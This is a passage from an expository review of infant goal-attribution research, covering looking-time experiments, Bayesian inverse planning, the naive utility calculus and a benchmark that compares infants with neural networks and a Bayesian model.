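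Their second experiment, with 83 twelve-month-olds, suggests that self-propulsion does matter when infants have few other cues. A yellow ball again touched a red one, which rolled straight to a blue ball with nothing in the way. For half of the babies, the red ball moved at once, as if the collision had pushed it. For the rest, it moved after a half-second delay, as if by itself. Each baby then saw three events: the red ball jumping over a new obstacle, bumping into it, and hopping through the air with no obstacle there.

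Babies who had seen the immediate launch looked at all three events for about the same time. Those who had seen the delay looked longer at the pointless hop than at the jump or the bump. The two groups differed reliably, so the half-second pause changed how the babies interpreted the movement. However, the babies in the delay group looked longer at the hop in only two of the six orders in which the researchers showed the events.

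Biro and colleagues had expected babies who saw a goal to be surprised by the bump, but the babies were not. Their explanation, which they admit they thought of afterwards, is that the red ball could have been heading for the blue ball, which fits a jump, or getting away from the yellow one, which fits a bump. They add that the babies had not settled on either goal, because those who looked much longer at the hop than at the jump also looked much longer at the hop than at the bump (r = 0.825).

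That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Both differences include the same hopping score, so they would have a correlation of about 0.5 even if the three looking times were unrelated and had equal spread. The simplest lesson of the experiment is probably that without equifinality, when one straight path is repeated without change, the movement is compatible with too many goals.

Researchers disagree about how widely infants attribute goals. Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016), in *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, conclude that infants appear to attribute goals only to animate and animated things, so telling the animate from the inanimate is an important part of the ability. Part of the disagreement is about words, since "animated" can cover a ball on a screen. But they also have a point about everyday life, where nearly everything that pursues a goal is a person or an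 animal, so a baby who uses that fact will usually be right.

Biro and colleagues allow for this by proposing that babies begin with the efficiency principle alone and then learn that goals, human features and self-propelled movement tend to go together. Appearance is a faster cue, since a baby can recognise a hand at a glance but has to watch a box for some time to find out whether it varies its route. But appearance can also mislead, as when what looks like a twig on a tree suddenly runs behind the trunk and we realise it isn't a twig.

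## Whether a goal requires a known preference

If a colleague takes the only sandwich left in the canteen, you can tell that she was after the sandwich, but not what she would have taken from a full counter. Babies may likewise be unable to predict where an agent will go next unless they know which of the available things it likes best. Most of the evidence comes from the object-swap test.

### Why a second object matters

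In that test, a baby watches someone repeatedly reach for one of two toys, and the toys then swap places. Woodward's babies, aged six and nine months, looked longer when the next reach was for the other toy. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) explains that researchers concluded babies connect a reach with a particular object rather than a particular place.

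Sirois and colleagues failed to find this effect, but many other teams have. Hobbs and Spelke (2015), in *Goal attributions and instrumental helping at 14 and 24 months of age*, confirmed it with 18 toddlers of about 14 months. They also cite evidence that babies do not expect a second person to go for the toy that the first person chose.

Luo and Baillargeon ran two versions of the test with their self-propelled box. In one, the box repeatedly approached one of two objects. In the other, it repeatedly approached the only object there. Both groups of five-month-olds then saw the same two objects together and watched the box approach one of them. The babies who had first seen two objects looked longer when the box went to the one it had not approached before. Those who had first seen only one looked equally long whichever object it went to.

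Later experiments found the same pattern in infants aged three and a half to twelve and a half months, with people as well as boxes as the agents. The effect disappeared even when a second object was present throughout but the agent could not see it.

This is odd because the box had repeatedly gone to its object, and persistence seems to be a good sign of a goal. David and Ann Premack thought that people attribute a goal to anything that persistently directs its actions at a single object.

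Luo and Baillargeon argue that the babies did attribute a goal to the box but could not use it to make a prediction. In the strongest statement of this view, which Hernik and Southgate quote from two of the pair's papers, Luo and Baillargeon had no doubt that the babies took reaching the object to be the agent's goal. They say, however, that when another object appeared, the babies had no information about which of the two the agent would prefer, and so could not predict what it would do. On this account, a goal that babies attribute with one set of options would not help them predict the agent's behavior once the set grew.

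Hernik and Southgate object that this would make goals nearly useless for prediction, because new things turn up all the time. Suppose a baby sees one person chasing another, and the two run into a crowd. Until she found out whether the pursuer preferred his target to each of the strangers, she would have to stop expecting the chase to continue.

They suggest instead that babies in the one-object version never attributed a goal at all. Perhaps babies need to see the agent take one object and leave another, rather than just keep going to the only object there. Both explanations fit the result with the hidden object, since an agent cannot choose or pass over something it cannot see.

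### A detour in place of a choice

To separate the two explanations, Hernik and Southgate gave babies a different reason to attribute a goal. If the one-object version fails because babies see no goal, this should restore the effect. If it fails because they lack information about preferences, the effect should still be absent, since they still don't know what the agent thinks of the new object.

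The agent was a red block that entered at the top of the screen, went around a brick wall and stopped beside a single object. The wall was narrow, medium or wide on different trials, and the detour varied to match. After four trials, the object moved to the other side of the screen and a new object took its place. The block then approached either the new object by a familiar path or the old object by an unfamiliar one.

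Two control groups saw the block take exactly the same paths during the first phase. For one group there was no wall. For the other, the wall was too short to make the detour necessary. Each of the three groups consisted of 16 nine-month-olds:

| What the babies saw first | Looking when the block went to the new object | Looking when it went to the old object | Babies who looked longer at the new object |
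|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary detour | 10.8 s | 7.4 s | 12 of 16 |
| Same paths, no wall | 5.1 s | 6.0 s | 7 of 16 |
| Same paths, wall too short | 7.6 s | 9.7 s | 8 of 16 |

Infants' responses to the two test events differed significantly after the necessary detour (F(1,30) = 5.26, p = 0.029), but not with no wall (p = 0.28) or with the short wall (p = 0.49). More importantly, this difference varied between the detour and no-wall groups in the first experiment (F(1,30) = 5.75, p = 0.023). When Hernik and Southgate analysed all three groups together, the detour group differed from both the no-wall group (p = 0.038) and the short-wall group (p = 0.048).

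Babies who saw the short wall formed no clear expectation, even though the block passed that wall too. This answers the possible objection that babies treated the wall as a second object that the block passed over, which would make its approach selective.

The preference account, at least in its strongest form, cannot explain these results. The babies did not know which object the block preferred, yet they expected it to keep going to the old one. They might have inferred from its detour that it valued the old object, but they still would not have known how much it valued the new one.

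### How much 16 babies can show

All of the significant p-values lie between 0.02 and 0.05, and the groups were small. A group of 16 has an 80% chance of showing a difference between two test events only if the true difference is at least about three quarters of a standard deviation. For a contrast between two such groups, the difference must be at least about one standard deviation. The average effect of a violated expectation in the studies that Kunin and colleagues pooled was 0.29. An experiment of this size that finds an effect will therefore tend to exaggerate it.

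Counting babies gives a similar result. Twelve of 16 looked longer at the new object after the necessary detour, and 16 tosses of a fair coin will split at least that unevenly about one time in 13. The researchers' test, which also used the size of each baby's difference in looking time, gave p = 0.034.

In their first experiment, Hernik and Southgate excluded 19 babies and kept 32. Most of those excluded were fussy or did not finish, but one was excluded because the difference in that baby's looking times was unusually large. Hernik coded the looking times for the main analysis himself, knowing the hypothesis. An assistant who did not know it coded a third of the babies and got almost identical times (r = 0.98), so bias in his coding is probably a minor worry.

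The babies who saw no wall also looked less at both test events, perhaps because they were bored. But the short-wall group's looking times were much closer to those of the babies who saw a necessary detour, so boredom does not explain that group's results.

Hernik and Southgate draw two conclusions, and their data support the first better than the second. The first is that babies can sometimes predict an agent's choice without knowing its preferences. One case is enough to show this, and they have one, with a fairly modest but significant result. The second is that babies attribute no goal when an agent goes straight to a lone object, and the evidence for it is a set of null results.

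A 2011 study by Biro and two colleagues also offers some support. They tested 12-month-olds with only one object present. The infants did not seem to attribute a goal to an agent that repeatedly reached straight for the object, but they did expect the agent to stay with the object if it had first needed to do something else to get it.

### Does a straight approach show a goal?

*Developmental Science* published three commentaries with the 2012 paper. Two of them, one by Luo and Choi and one by Kuhlmeier and Robson, rejected the idea that babies see no goal in the one-object version. Hernik and Southgate's reply, *Theories, evidence and intuitions about infants' attributions of goals*, reports that both pairs think babies would naturally see a goal in a direct approach to a single object. Hernik and Southgate do not count the third commentator, Biro, among those who reject their conclusion.

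The critics' view is intuitive, and arguably the principle of rational action supports it too. A straight line is the most efficient way to reach an object when nothing is in the way, so an observer who follows the principle has reason to treat the object as the goal. Hernik and Southgate answer that a straight path with no obstacle gives babies nothing to judge efficiency by.

A straight approach to an object may be only weak evidence that the object is the goal. The same path would be just as efficient for reaching that spot on the floor, and something that only rolls in straight lines would also follow it. A detour that goes only as far around a wall as it needs to rules out more of these possibilities.

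Looking times in the object-swap test cannot distinguish a baby who sees no goal from one who sees a goal but cannot rank the objects, because both will look equally long at the two events. A better test leaves out the second object and changes the route. Biro and colleagues' experiment with the rolling red ball came close to this, and its result suggests that 12-month-olds learn something from a straight approach, at least when the ball seems to start by itself.

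### Choosing one thing over everything else

Babies may need to know what an agent likes in general, but not how it ranks two particular objects. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015), in *Infants' representations of others' goals*, tested this by keeping one object on the stage and changing the other on every trial. The constant object might be a rubber duck, and the others a shoe brush, a plastic carrot and so on.

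Sixteen seven-month-olds saw a hand pick up the duck and shake it every time. When the hand took a new object instead, 14 of the 16 looked longer than when it took the duck again. The average difference was 6.2 seconds (p < 0.001). The babies had never seen the hand choose between the duck and that object, but they had seen it choose the duck over as many as 14 others.

Robson and Kuhlmeier reported a similar result on a 2013 conference poster. Nine-month-olds who had seen a person take one object rather than another looked longer when she then passed over that object for a new one. Those who had seen her take the first object when it was alone did not look longer.

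By then Baillargeon and her colleagues were revising their explanation. In 2014 they proposed that babies infer a general positive disposition, concluding that the agent likes the duck rather than that it prefers the duck to the brush. Choosing between objects is one sign of such a disposition, and effort can be another. Feiman and colleagues consider this the simplest interpretation of their result.

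On the revised account, babies can predict that the block will return to its old object, so the account no longer conflicts with Hernik and Southgate's main result. The two sides still disagree about how babies interpret a straight approach to a lone object, and about whether babies think in terms of goals or preferences.

The other half of Feiman and colleagues' experiment makes a full ranking less plausible. Another 16 seven-month-olds saw the hand take the new object every time and leave the duck. All eight adults who watched this predicted that the hand would keep leaving the duck. But only 4 of the 16 babies looked longer when the hand took the duck. On average, the 16 babies looked 3.5 seconds longer when it took another new object. Fourteen-month-olds showed no difference.

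If babies represented the agent's preferences as a ranking, they should have been able to use it in both cases, because ranking the newcomers above the duck is the same as ranking the duck below them. They seem to have registered only what the hand reached for.

Inattention to the duck probably doesn't explain the result. In a third experiment, the objects rose on hidden wires with no hand in sight, and 14 of 16 seven-month-olds looked longer when the object that had always stayed still began to move. But "anything but the duck" is a strange preference, and Feiman and colleagues accept that babies might recognise avoidance if, for example, the hand hovered over the duck before turning away.

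### When the choices conflict

Babies might be able to attribute a goal without information about preferences and still take that information into account when they have it. You can see that your colleague is reaching for the cheese without knowing whether she prefers it to ham. But if she has taken cheese on some days and ham on others, you may no longer expect her to take cheese tomorrow. Hernik and Southgate's block always went to the same object during the first phase, so their experiment cannot show how babies respond to an agent that switches between objects.

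*Infants' Understanding of Preferences When Agents Make Inconsistent Choices* (Luo and colleagues, 2017) reports a direct test with babies of eight and a half months. The babies responded as though a woman preferred an object if she chose it three or four times in a row, but not if she chose it three times and the other object once.

An action task gave a matching result. When the woman asked for "the toy" without saying which, the babies reached for the stuffed animal she had consistently chosen, according to Washington University's *Infants know what we like best, study finds*.

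So one conflicting choice in four can remove the expectation, but this does not necessarily mean that babies demand coherent preferences. An observer who merely counts choices would also become less confident. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way of estimating from a few cases, gives the chance that she will choose the same object again:

chance = (times she chose it + 1) ÷ (all her choices + 2)

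The chance is 4/5, or 80%, after three choices out of three, and 4/6, or 67%, after three out of four. A baby who counted this way would expect the usual object less strongly in the second case, and an experiment might miss the weaker expectation.

Older infants can sometimes overlook an exception. In *Infants' Reasoning About Others' Preferences*, a dissertation by Duh, an experimenter chose the taller of two objects in three examples and the shorter in one. Fourteen-month-olds detected her preference for taller things only if the exception came last. The totals were the same in every order, so counting alone does not explain this result. The infants may have decided what she liked from the first three choices and then treated the last as a slip.

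A baby who cannot predict the woman's next choice may still think that she was reaching for the toy she took. The experiments suggest that conflicting choices weaken babies' expectation of a lasting goal, but not that an action must fit a coherent set of preferences before babies will see a goal in it. Researchers could test this broader claim by showing babies an agent that makes necessary detours to two objects in turn, then checking whether the babies still expect it to take the shortest path to whichever one it is approaching.

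### Preferences that fit together

Coherence also requires choices between different pairs of objects to be consistent. In a 2014 experiment by Mou, Province and Luo, an agent chose A over B and B over C. In what looks like transitive inference, sixteen-month-olds then expected the agent to choose A over C, though they had not seen that pair before.

With only three objects, a toddler could predict the agent's choice without combining its two earlier choices. The agent had always taken A when it could and had never taken C, so remembering only what it went for would be enough. The experiment with the duck suggests that infants do remember this kind of thing. With five objects, A to E, the agent would take B in one pairing and leave it in another, and likewise for D, so an expectation that it would take B over D would be better evidence that toddlers combine the choices.

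Even then, toddlers would only have shown that they can extend a coherent ranking. Testing whether they need one to attribute goals would require showing them an agent that chooses A over B, B over C and then C over A. If they do need a coherent ranking, they should stop treating that agent's actions as goal-directed.

Coherence across contexts seems to matter even less to young infants. Hobbs and Spelke cite an experiment in which nine-month-olds used a person's earlier choice to interpret her later actions in the same room, but not after everyone had moved to another room.

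Their own experiments found a similar limit in toddlers. An actor chose one of two objects, and later asked the child for help when both were out of her reach and sight. Children of 24 months used her earlier choice to decide which object to give her. Fourteen-month-olds handed her something without using her earlier choice, even though toddlers of that age had passed the object-swap test.

This is hard to reconcile with the eight-month-olds who reached for the woman's usual toy. The younger babies may have found that toy more interesting because she had chosen it, without intending to satisfy her preference. The tasks also differed, so the age difference alone does not show that babies lose the ability.

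### Choosing the better option

If the preference explanation is right, babies must compare the utility of what an agent takes with the utility of what it leaves. Utility here means how rewarding an outcome is to the agent minus the effort of reaching it. In *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal that can be reached*, Schlingloff-Nemecz, Csibra and colleagues (2024) made the comparison easy by using two identical balls, one closer to the agent than the other.

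Forty-eight infants aged 14 to 16 months watched an agent set off and then freeze before it was clear which ball it would approach. An eye tracker recorded where the infants looked. On average, 61% of their looking at the two balls went to the closer one, reliably more than half. In a control scene with two open doorways but no balls, the closer doorway got 54%, which was not reliably more than half.

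The team planned two analyses in advance, and only this one supported their prediction. When they compared the two scenes directly, they found no evidence of a difference. That comparison is the fairer test, for the same reason as with control groups in looking-time studies. The researchers also acknowledge that the infants may have looked for something the agent might want and stopped at the first ball they found.

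Evidence from other ages is mixed. An earlier study by the same team found no sign that ten-month-olds expected an agent to choose the object behind the lower of two walls. Scott and Baillargeon reported in 2013 that 16-month-olds looked longer when an agent chose the option that took more steps. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues point out that if younger babies cannot compare options, the usual preference-based explanation of the object-swap test is hard to defend, because babies pass that test at about five months.

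*Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment testing whether infants understand helping as raising someone else's utility. Twelve-month-olds watched a helper clear an obstacle so that another agent could take a shorter path to a strawberry. Each of the three versions had 24 infants.

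The researchers reported their results as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect versus no effect. A value above 1 favours an effect.

| Test events | Looking at the predicted event | Looking at the other event | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper opens the shorter path, or a longer one | 17.8 s | 20.8 s | 0.54 |
| Helper removes an obstacle in the way, or an irrelevant one | 16.4 s | 15.9 s | 0.11 |
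| Agent goes straight to the strawberry, or makes a needless detour | 10.0 s | 17.3 s | 323.59 |

The babies strongly expected the agent to take an efficient path for itself. In the middle row, the data were about nine times as likely if the babies did not expect the helper to remove the useful obstacle than if they did. The last row used the same introductory films, so the babies could evidently follow the scene and identify the agent's goal.

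We might expect this gap if babies can judge how efficiently an agent reaches an end state before they can treat another agent's utility as a goal. But a scene with two agents is also harder to follow, and the researchers call the infant results somewhat inconclusive. Three-year-olds did identify the agent who reduced the other's effort as the helper, but they did not choose the most useful obstacle when asked to help.

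### Which combinations of cues are enough?

No cue appears in every success in the table below. Babies can attribute a goal to an agent that takes efficient and varied detours without showing selectivity, or to one that is selective but takes no detour. Familiarity also matters, since babies of six and nine months responded to a grasping hand but not to the back of a hand. Each "no" is only a null result, usually from a group of fewer than 20 babies.

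The table lists efficiency as a cue only where an obstacle made efficiency possible to judge. "Effect" means a visible change in the object. Kamewari and Csibra used the detour test, and the other experiments tested whether babies expected the agent to stay with its object.

| What the babies saw first | Cues | Age | Goal-based expectation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand grasps one of two toys (Woodward) | Selectivity | 6 and 9 months | Yes |
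| Back of hand touches one of two toys (Woodward) | Selectivity | 6 and 9 months | No |
| Box approaches one of two objects (Luo and Baillargeon) | Selectivity | 5 months | Yes |
| Box approaches the only object (Luo and Baillargeon) | None of the four | 5 months | No |
| Woman chooses one toy three times, the other once (Luo and colleagues) | Inconsistent selectivity | 8½ months | No |
| Block makes necessary detours of different widths (Hernik and Southgate) | Efficiency, variation | 9 months | Yes |
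| Block makes the same detours needlessly (Hernik and Southgate) | Variation | 9 months | No |
| Box always rounds an obstacle in the same way (Kamewari and colleagues) | Efficiency | 6½ months | No, but yes for a person or robot |
| Box rounds an obstacle on either side (Csibra) | Efficiency, variation | 6½ months | Yes |
| Back of hand pushes one of two toys (Király and colleagues) | Selectivity, effect | 6, 8 and 10 months | Yes at 8 and 10 months, no at 6 |
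| Rod acts on one of two toys in the same way each time (Biro and Leslie) | Selectivity, effect | About 6 months and older | Yes, except in the youngest |
| Rod acts on one of two toys in varied ways (Biro and Leslie) | Selectivity, effect, variation | About 6 months | Yes |
| Hand picks up the same toy while its partner and position change (Feiman and colleagues) | Selectivity, effect, variation | 7 months | Yes |

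## The inference written as a calculation, and machines that attempt it

Several combinations of cues lead babies to attribute a goal, so they may be weighing evidence rather than going through a checklist. Probability theory describes how to weigh evidence, and we can use it to check whether the principle of rational action implies the results of the detour test.

Many goals can explain the same action. *'Obsessed with goals'* (Csibra and Gergely, 2007) gives the example of a friend pouring water from a bottle into a cup. She might be filling the cup, emptying the bottle, cooling the cup or measuring the water. Similarly, countless arrangements of objects could produce the same image on the retina. The visual system narrows them down partly by assuming that light comes from above. Csibra and Gergely think observers narrow down the possible goals of an action by assuming that it is efficient.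 Both assumptions are sometimes wrong, but right often enough to be useful.

### From a path back to a goal

Inverse planning means inferring a goal by asking which goal would make the observed actions a good plan. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, express this with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path, scene) ∝ P(path | goal, scene) × P(goal | scene)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the vertical bar means "given". The left term is the probability of a goal once the observer has seen the path and the scene, including any walls. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with this goal would take this path in this scene. The last term is the prior, the probability of that goal before the agent moved.

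Efficiency enters through the likelihood. Suppose an agent chooses among the open paths to its goal, and the probability of each path falls exponentially with its cost:

P(path | goal, scene) = exp(−β × C(path)) ÷ Σ exp(−β × C(path′))

C(path) is the cost of the path, measured here in steps. The sum Σ runs over every open path to the goal, each written path′, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β is the agent's sensitivity to cost. If β is 0, the agent ignores cost and is equally likely to take any path to the goal. If β is large, it nearly always takes the path with the lowest cost.

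This version is slightly simpler than the one Baker and colleagues used, which applies the rule to each step rather than to whole paths. Their agent compares its possible next moves by how much effort the rest of the journey is likely to take.

### Four detours, with and without a wall

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A disc can take a direct path to a target (4 steps), a detour to the target (8 steps) or a path that leads somewhere else (8 steps). One hypothesis is that the disc's goal is to reach the target, with β = 1. The other is that it has no goal and picks an open path at random.

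Suppose first that a wall blocks the direct path and the disc takes the detour. A disc with the goal has no other way to get there, so it takes the detour with probability 1. A random disc takes it half the time. Each detour therefore favours the goal hypothesis by 2 to 1, and four detours favour it by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16 to 1. An observer who started with even odds should be 94% sure of the goal after four detours.

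Without the wall, a disc with the goal would rarely take the detour:

P(detour | goal, no wall) = e⁻⁸ ÷ (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁸) ≈ 0.018

A disc pursuing the goal would take the detour with probability 0.018, while a random disc would take it a third of the time. The ratio is 0.018 ÷ 0.333, or about 0.05 to 1, so each detour is now strong evidence against the goal. After four detours, the odds against the goal are more than 100,000 to 1.

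To get a prediction for the test, the observer averages what the two hypotheses predict, giving more weight to the more probable one. With no wall in the test, the predictions are:

| What the disc did four times | Direct path | Detour | Path elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour round a wall | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| Same detour with no wall | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Babies' looking times in the detour test and its control fit this pattern. This shows that one assumption about efficiency is enough to produce both results, but it doesn't prove that babies calculate anything.

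### The rival hypothesis matters

The 16 to 1 ratio depends on what the observer thinks a disc without a goal would do. If such a disc would pick a path at random once and then stick to it, it has a one in two chance of making the detour on all four trials, so the evidence for a goal stays at 2 to 1 however often the detour is repeated. To rule out a disc like this, the observer needs to see the route vary, which may be why Csibra's box had to go round both sides of its obstacle.

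The same point helps with the dispute about straight approaches. With nothing in the way, a disc with the goal takes the direct path 98% of the time and a random disc 33%, so a straight approach favours the goal by almost 3 to 1, which is more than the necessary detour does. But a ball rolled towards the target would also take the direct path, so if that is the alternative, a straight approach is no evidence of a goal. Hernik and Southgate's view that babies see no goal in a straight approach makes sense only if babies have something like the rolling ball in mind.

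The result also depends on how careful a planner the observer expects the disc to be. When β is below about 0.17, even the needless detour is slight evidence for the goal, because the disc still ends up at the target.

The example doesn't fit an earlier finding by Liu and Spelke. Babies who had seen a ball make only needless jumps still expected it to jump efficiently once a barrier was in its way. An observer who had practically ruled out a goal would not expect this. To explain the result, the calculation must include another reason for the needless jumps, such as a goal that changes from one scene to the next.

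### How adults' judgements compare

Baker and colleagues tested several versions of inverse planning on adults, including one in which goals can change. Participants watched films of "aliens", small discs moving through a maze with three marked places, A, B and C. In the first experiment, the film paused partway and 16 adults rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal.

Some mazes had a solid wall and others had a wall with a gap in it. When an alien went round a solid wall, viewers thought at first that A and B were about equally likely. When it took the same path round a wall with a gap, they thought B was less likely, evidently because the alien had not used the gap, which would have been a shortcut to B.

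In the second experiment, another 16 adults saw a longer stretch of the path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 adults saw example paths and predicted how the alien would travel from a new starting point. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with the adults' answers, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Model | Goal during the film | Goal in hindsight | Next path |
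|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal can include a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Goal is whatever the alien last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last row is a rule of thumb that ignores most of the path. In the first experiment it did almost as well as the best model, because an alien's latest move usually points towards its goal. It failed when the latest move fitted both A and B. In those cases, viewers relied on the earlier part of the path, and rated A nearly twice as likely as B if the alien had gone round a wall with a gap.

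In the third experiment, people inferred that the alien meant to stop on the way when it kept passing through the same out-of-the-way spot, especially from different starting points. Baker and colleagues relate this to Heider's idea of equifinality.

The correlations are impressive for such simple models, but no single version does best throughout. People seem to switch between ideas of what a goal can be, and the calculation doesn't explain how they decide which one to use. The researchers also told participants that the aliens were intelligent, so the experiments test how people choose between goals, not how they decide whether something has a goal at all. The second question is harder when the thing is a disc on a screen.

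The prediction experiment also kept the maze the same, whereas the detour test removes the obstacle. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) had already shown in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* that this kind of model can predict what an agent will do when the constraints change.

### Reward minus cost

So far the disc either has the goal or doesn't, and the calculation doesn't include how much reaching the target is worth. But people give up on goals that take too much effort. Csibra and Gergely similarly describe an observer searching for an end state that would be "reasonably worth the effort".

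The naive utility calculus builds this into the inference. It is a theory of how ordinary people think about choices, and "naive" means only that they need no training in economics to do so. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, write its central assumption as:

U(A, S) = R(S) − C(A)

Here A is an action the agent could take, and S is the state that action would bring about. R(S) is the reward of that state to the agent, C(A) is the cost of the action, and U is the utility. Observers assume that agents try to maximize U, so they can work backwards from an agent's actions to its rewards.

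By age five, children explain actions in terms of rewards and costs, but when Liu and Spelke wrote their paper, it was unclear whether infants do too. Liu and colleagues tested this with 80 ten-month-olds. In the first of three experiments, an animated agent jumped a low barrier to reach one target but turned back from a medium barrier. To reach the other target, it jumped the medium barrier but turned back from a high one.

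Suppose the barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to get past, and turning back has a utility of 0. The first target must then be worth between 1 and 2, and the second between 2 and 3. The babies had seen the agent reach each target equally often, so they couldn't infer its preference by counting.

In the test, both targets were equally easy to reach. The second experiment replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness, and the third with gaps of different widths:

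| Obstacle | Babies | Looking when the agent chose the lower-value target | Looking when it chose the higher-value target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

The difference was significant each time (p = 0.019, 0.015 and 0.018). The last two tests were one-tailed, so they could detect a difference only in the predicted direction, but both p-values stay below 0.05 when doubled.

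The consistency across obstacles is the strongest part of the evidence. The researchers used ramps to control for the distance and speed of travel, and the gaps involved no extra climbing, so no single feature of the path explains all three results. It is less certain whether the babies were responding to effort or risk. Before the third experiment, they watched a ball fall into each gap and shatter, so a wide gap may have looked dangerous rather than tiring.

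### Did Hernik and Southgate's babies know what the block preferred?

Liu and colleagues' result suggests another explanation for the finding that nine-month-olds need no information about preferences. The babies in that experiment never saw the red block choose between two objects, but they saw it make a long detour to reach one. If babies infer how much an agent values a goal from the effort it makes to reach it, the detour gave them some information about which preferences to attribute to the block.

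Suppose rewards are measured in steps, and any object is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 12 steps to the block. A new object, which the block has never approached, is worth 6 on average. If the block makes a necessary detour of 8 steps to reach another object, that object must be worth between 8 and 12, or 10 on average. There is an 83% chance (10 ÷ 12) that this old object is worth more to the block than the new one. If both are equally easy to reach, an observer should expect the block to go to the old one.

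A straight approach of 4 steps shows only that the object is worth at least 4, so the chance that it is worth more than the new object is 67%. A small experiment could easily miss such a weak expectation. This would explain why babies showed no expectation after seeing the box go straight to a lone object.

An efficient agent would never take a needless detour of 8 steps to something it could reach in 4, so the observer cannot conclude that the goal was worth 8 steps to it. This fits the results of both of Hernik and Southgate's control groups.

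Both the value explanation and Hernik and Southgate's own, in which the detour shows babies what the goal is, therefore fit the results. Liu and colleagues' babies were only about a month older, so nine-month-olds could plausibly infer value too. But the agents in Liu and colleagues' study also turned back from some obstacles, which gave the babies an upper limit on each target's value. Hernik and Southgate's block never turned back, and nobody has shown that nine-month-olds infer value without that information.

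An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding trials in which the block turns back. One group of babies would see it make a necessary detour of 3 steps but turn back when the detour took 4. The other group would see it make a detour of 8 steps but turn back when it took 9. Both groups would then see the old object and a new one, equally easy to reach.

If the detour only reveals the goal, both groups should expect the block to go to the old object, because every detour it made was efficient. If babies infer value, only the second group should expect this. On the same illustrative assumptions, the chance that the old object is worth more than the new one is 71% in the second group and 29% in the first. Both groups would see the block give up equally often, so giving up could not by itself explain a difference between them.

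The experiment would have to be large. If the groups differed by 0.4 of a standard deviation, the researchers would need about 100 babies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Researchers have also tested whether machines can make these inferences from films. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of tests that both infants and machines can take. Each film shows a grid from above, with simple shapes as the agents and objects. After eight films in which an agent behaves consistently, the observer sees either an expected or an unexpected outcome.

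The benchmark includes a version of the object-swap test and a version of the detour test. Other tasks ask whether the observer expects:

- an agent that has always taken needless detours to go on doing so
- a new agent to share the first agent's preference
- an agent to settle for another object when a barrier surrounds its usual one
- an agent to fetch a key only when it needs one to unlock a barrier

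In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed the films to 11-month-olds over video calls. In the main experiment, 47 to 49 babies took each of the six tasks. They looked longer at the unexpected outcome in the object-swap task (p = 0.049) and the detour task (p = 0.008), but not in the other four.

A smaller first experiment, with 24 babies per task, had found the same two effects. Its published result for the detour task appears to contain an error, because F(1,23) = 2.60 would give p = 0.12, not the reported 0.016. A t value of 2.60 would give 0.016, so the researchers may have printed F instead of t.

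Stojnić and colleagues also conclude that babies expect efficiency from an agent that has been inefficient so far, but the evidence for this is weak. Babies who had watched an inefficient agent did not look reliably longer when it took another needless detour (p = 0.119). The researchers base their conclusion on the lack of a significant difference between this result and the one for the efficient agent (p = 0.484). But that is also a null result, and both results are compatible with babies having a weaker expectation of the inefficient agent, or none.

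### What the neural networks learned

The same study tested three neural networks, which learn from examples rather than programmed rules. Two predicted the agent's next movement, and the third predicted the next frame of the film. The researchers trained all three on thousands of similar films, all with expected outcomes. They used a network's largest prediction error in each test film as the counterpart of a baby's looking time.

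All three networks made larger errors when a previously efficient agent took a needless detour than when it stayed efficient, and this difference was even clearer for the networks than for the babies. In the object-swap task, however, one network predicted that the agent would return to its old location, and the other two favoured neither the location nor the object.

Across all six tasks, the networks' responses did not closely match the babies'. The mismatch, measured by comparing average scores, ranged from 0.297 to 0.492 for the networks. A hypothetical observer with no expectations was a closer match, at 0.143, partly because the babies showed no clear expectation in most of the tasks.

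### A Bayesian model passes the benchmark

Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, used inverse planning instead. From the first eight films, their model estimates the probability that the agent will pick each object, and β, which they treat as the agent's efficiency. An agent that keeps taking needless detours gets a low β, so another one no longer counts as unusual.

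The model rates an outcome as implausible if the agent goes for an unexpected object, moves with unexpected efficiency or does something that the model cannot otherwise explain. Its score is the percentage of pairs in which it rates the expected outcome as more plausible than the unexpected one, so guessing would score 50%. The table compares these scores with those of the original benchmark's three networks, which had the same basic designs as the ones in the infant study:

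| Unexpected outcome | Did infants look reliably longer? | Bayesian model | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes to a new object in the old place | Yes | 99.7% | 26–48% |
| Agent repeats a detour that is no longer needed | Yes | 94.9% | 93–99% |
| Needless detour by an efficient agent, compared with an inefficient one | No | 96.6% | 50–74% |
| Familiar agent switches objects, compared with a new agent | No | 99.2% | 48–50% |
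| Agent switches objects although its usual one is accessible | No | 99.7% | 74–82% |
| Agent fetches a key it doesn't need | No | 98.5% | 67–80% |

The Bayesian model had an advantage in this comparison because it received the position of everything in the grid, whereas the networks had to work from video. It also started with a description of how agents move and what keys do, so it had much less to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that building in this knowledge takes effort, and that more realistic scenes would take more.

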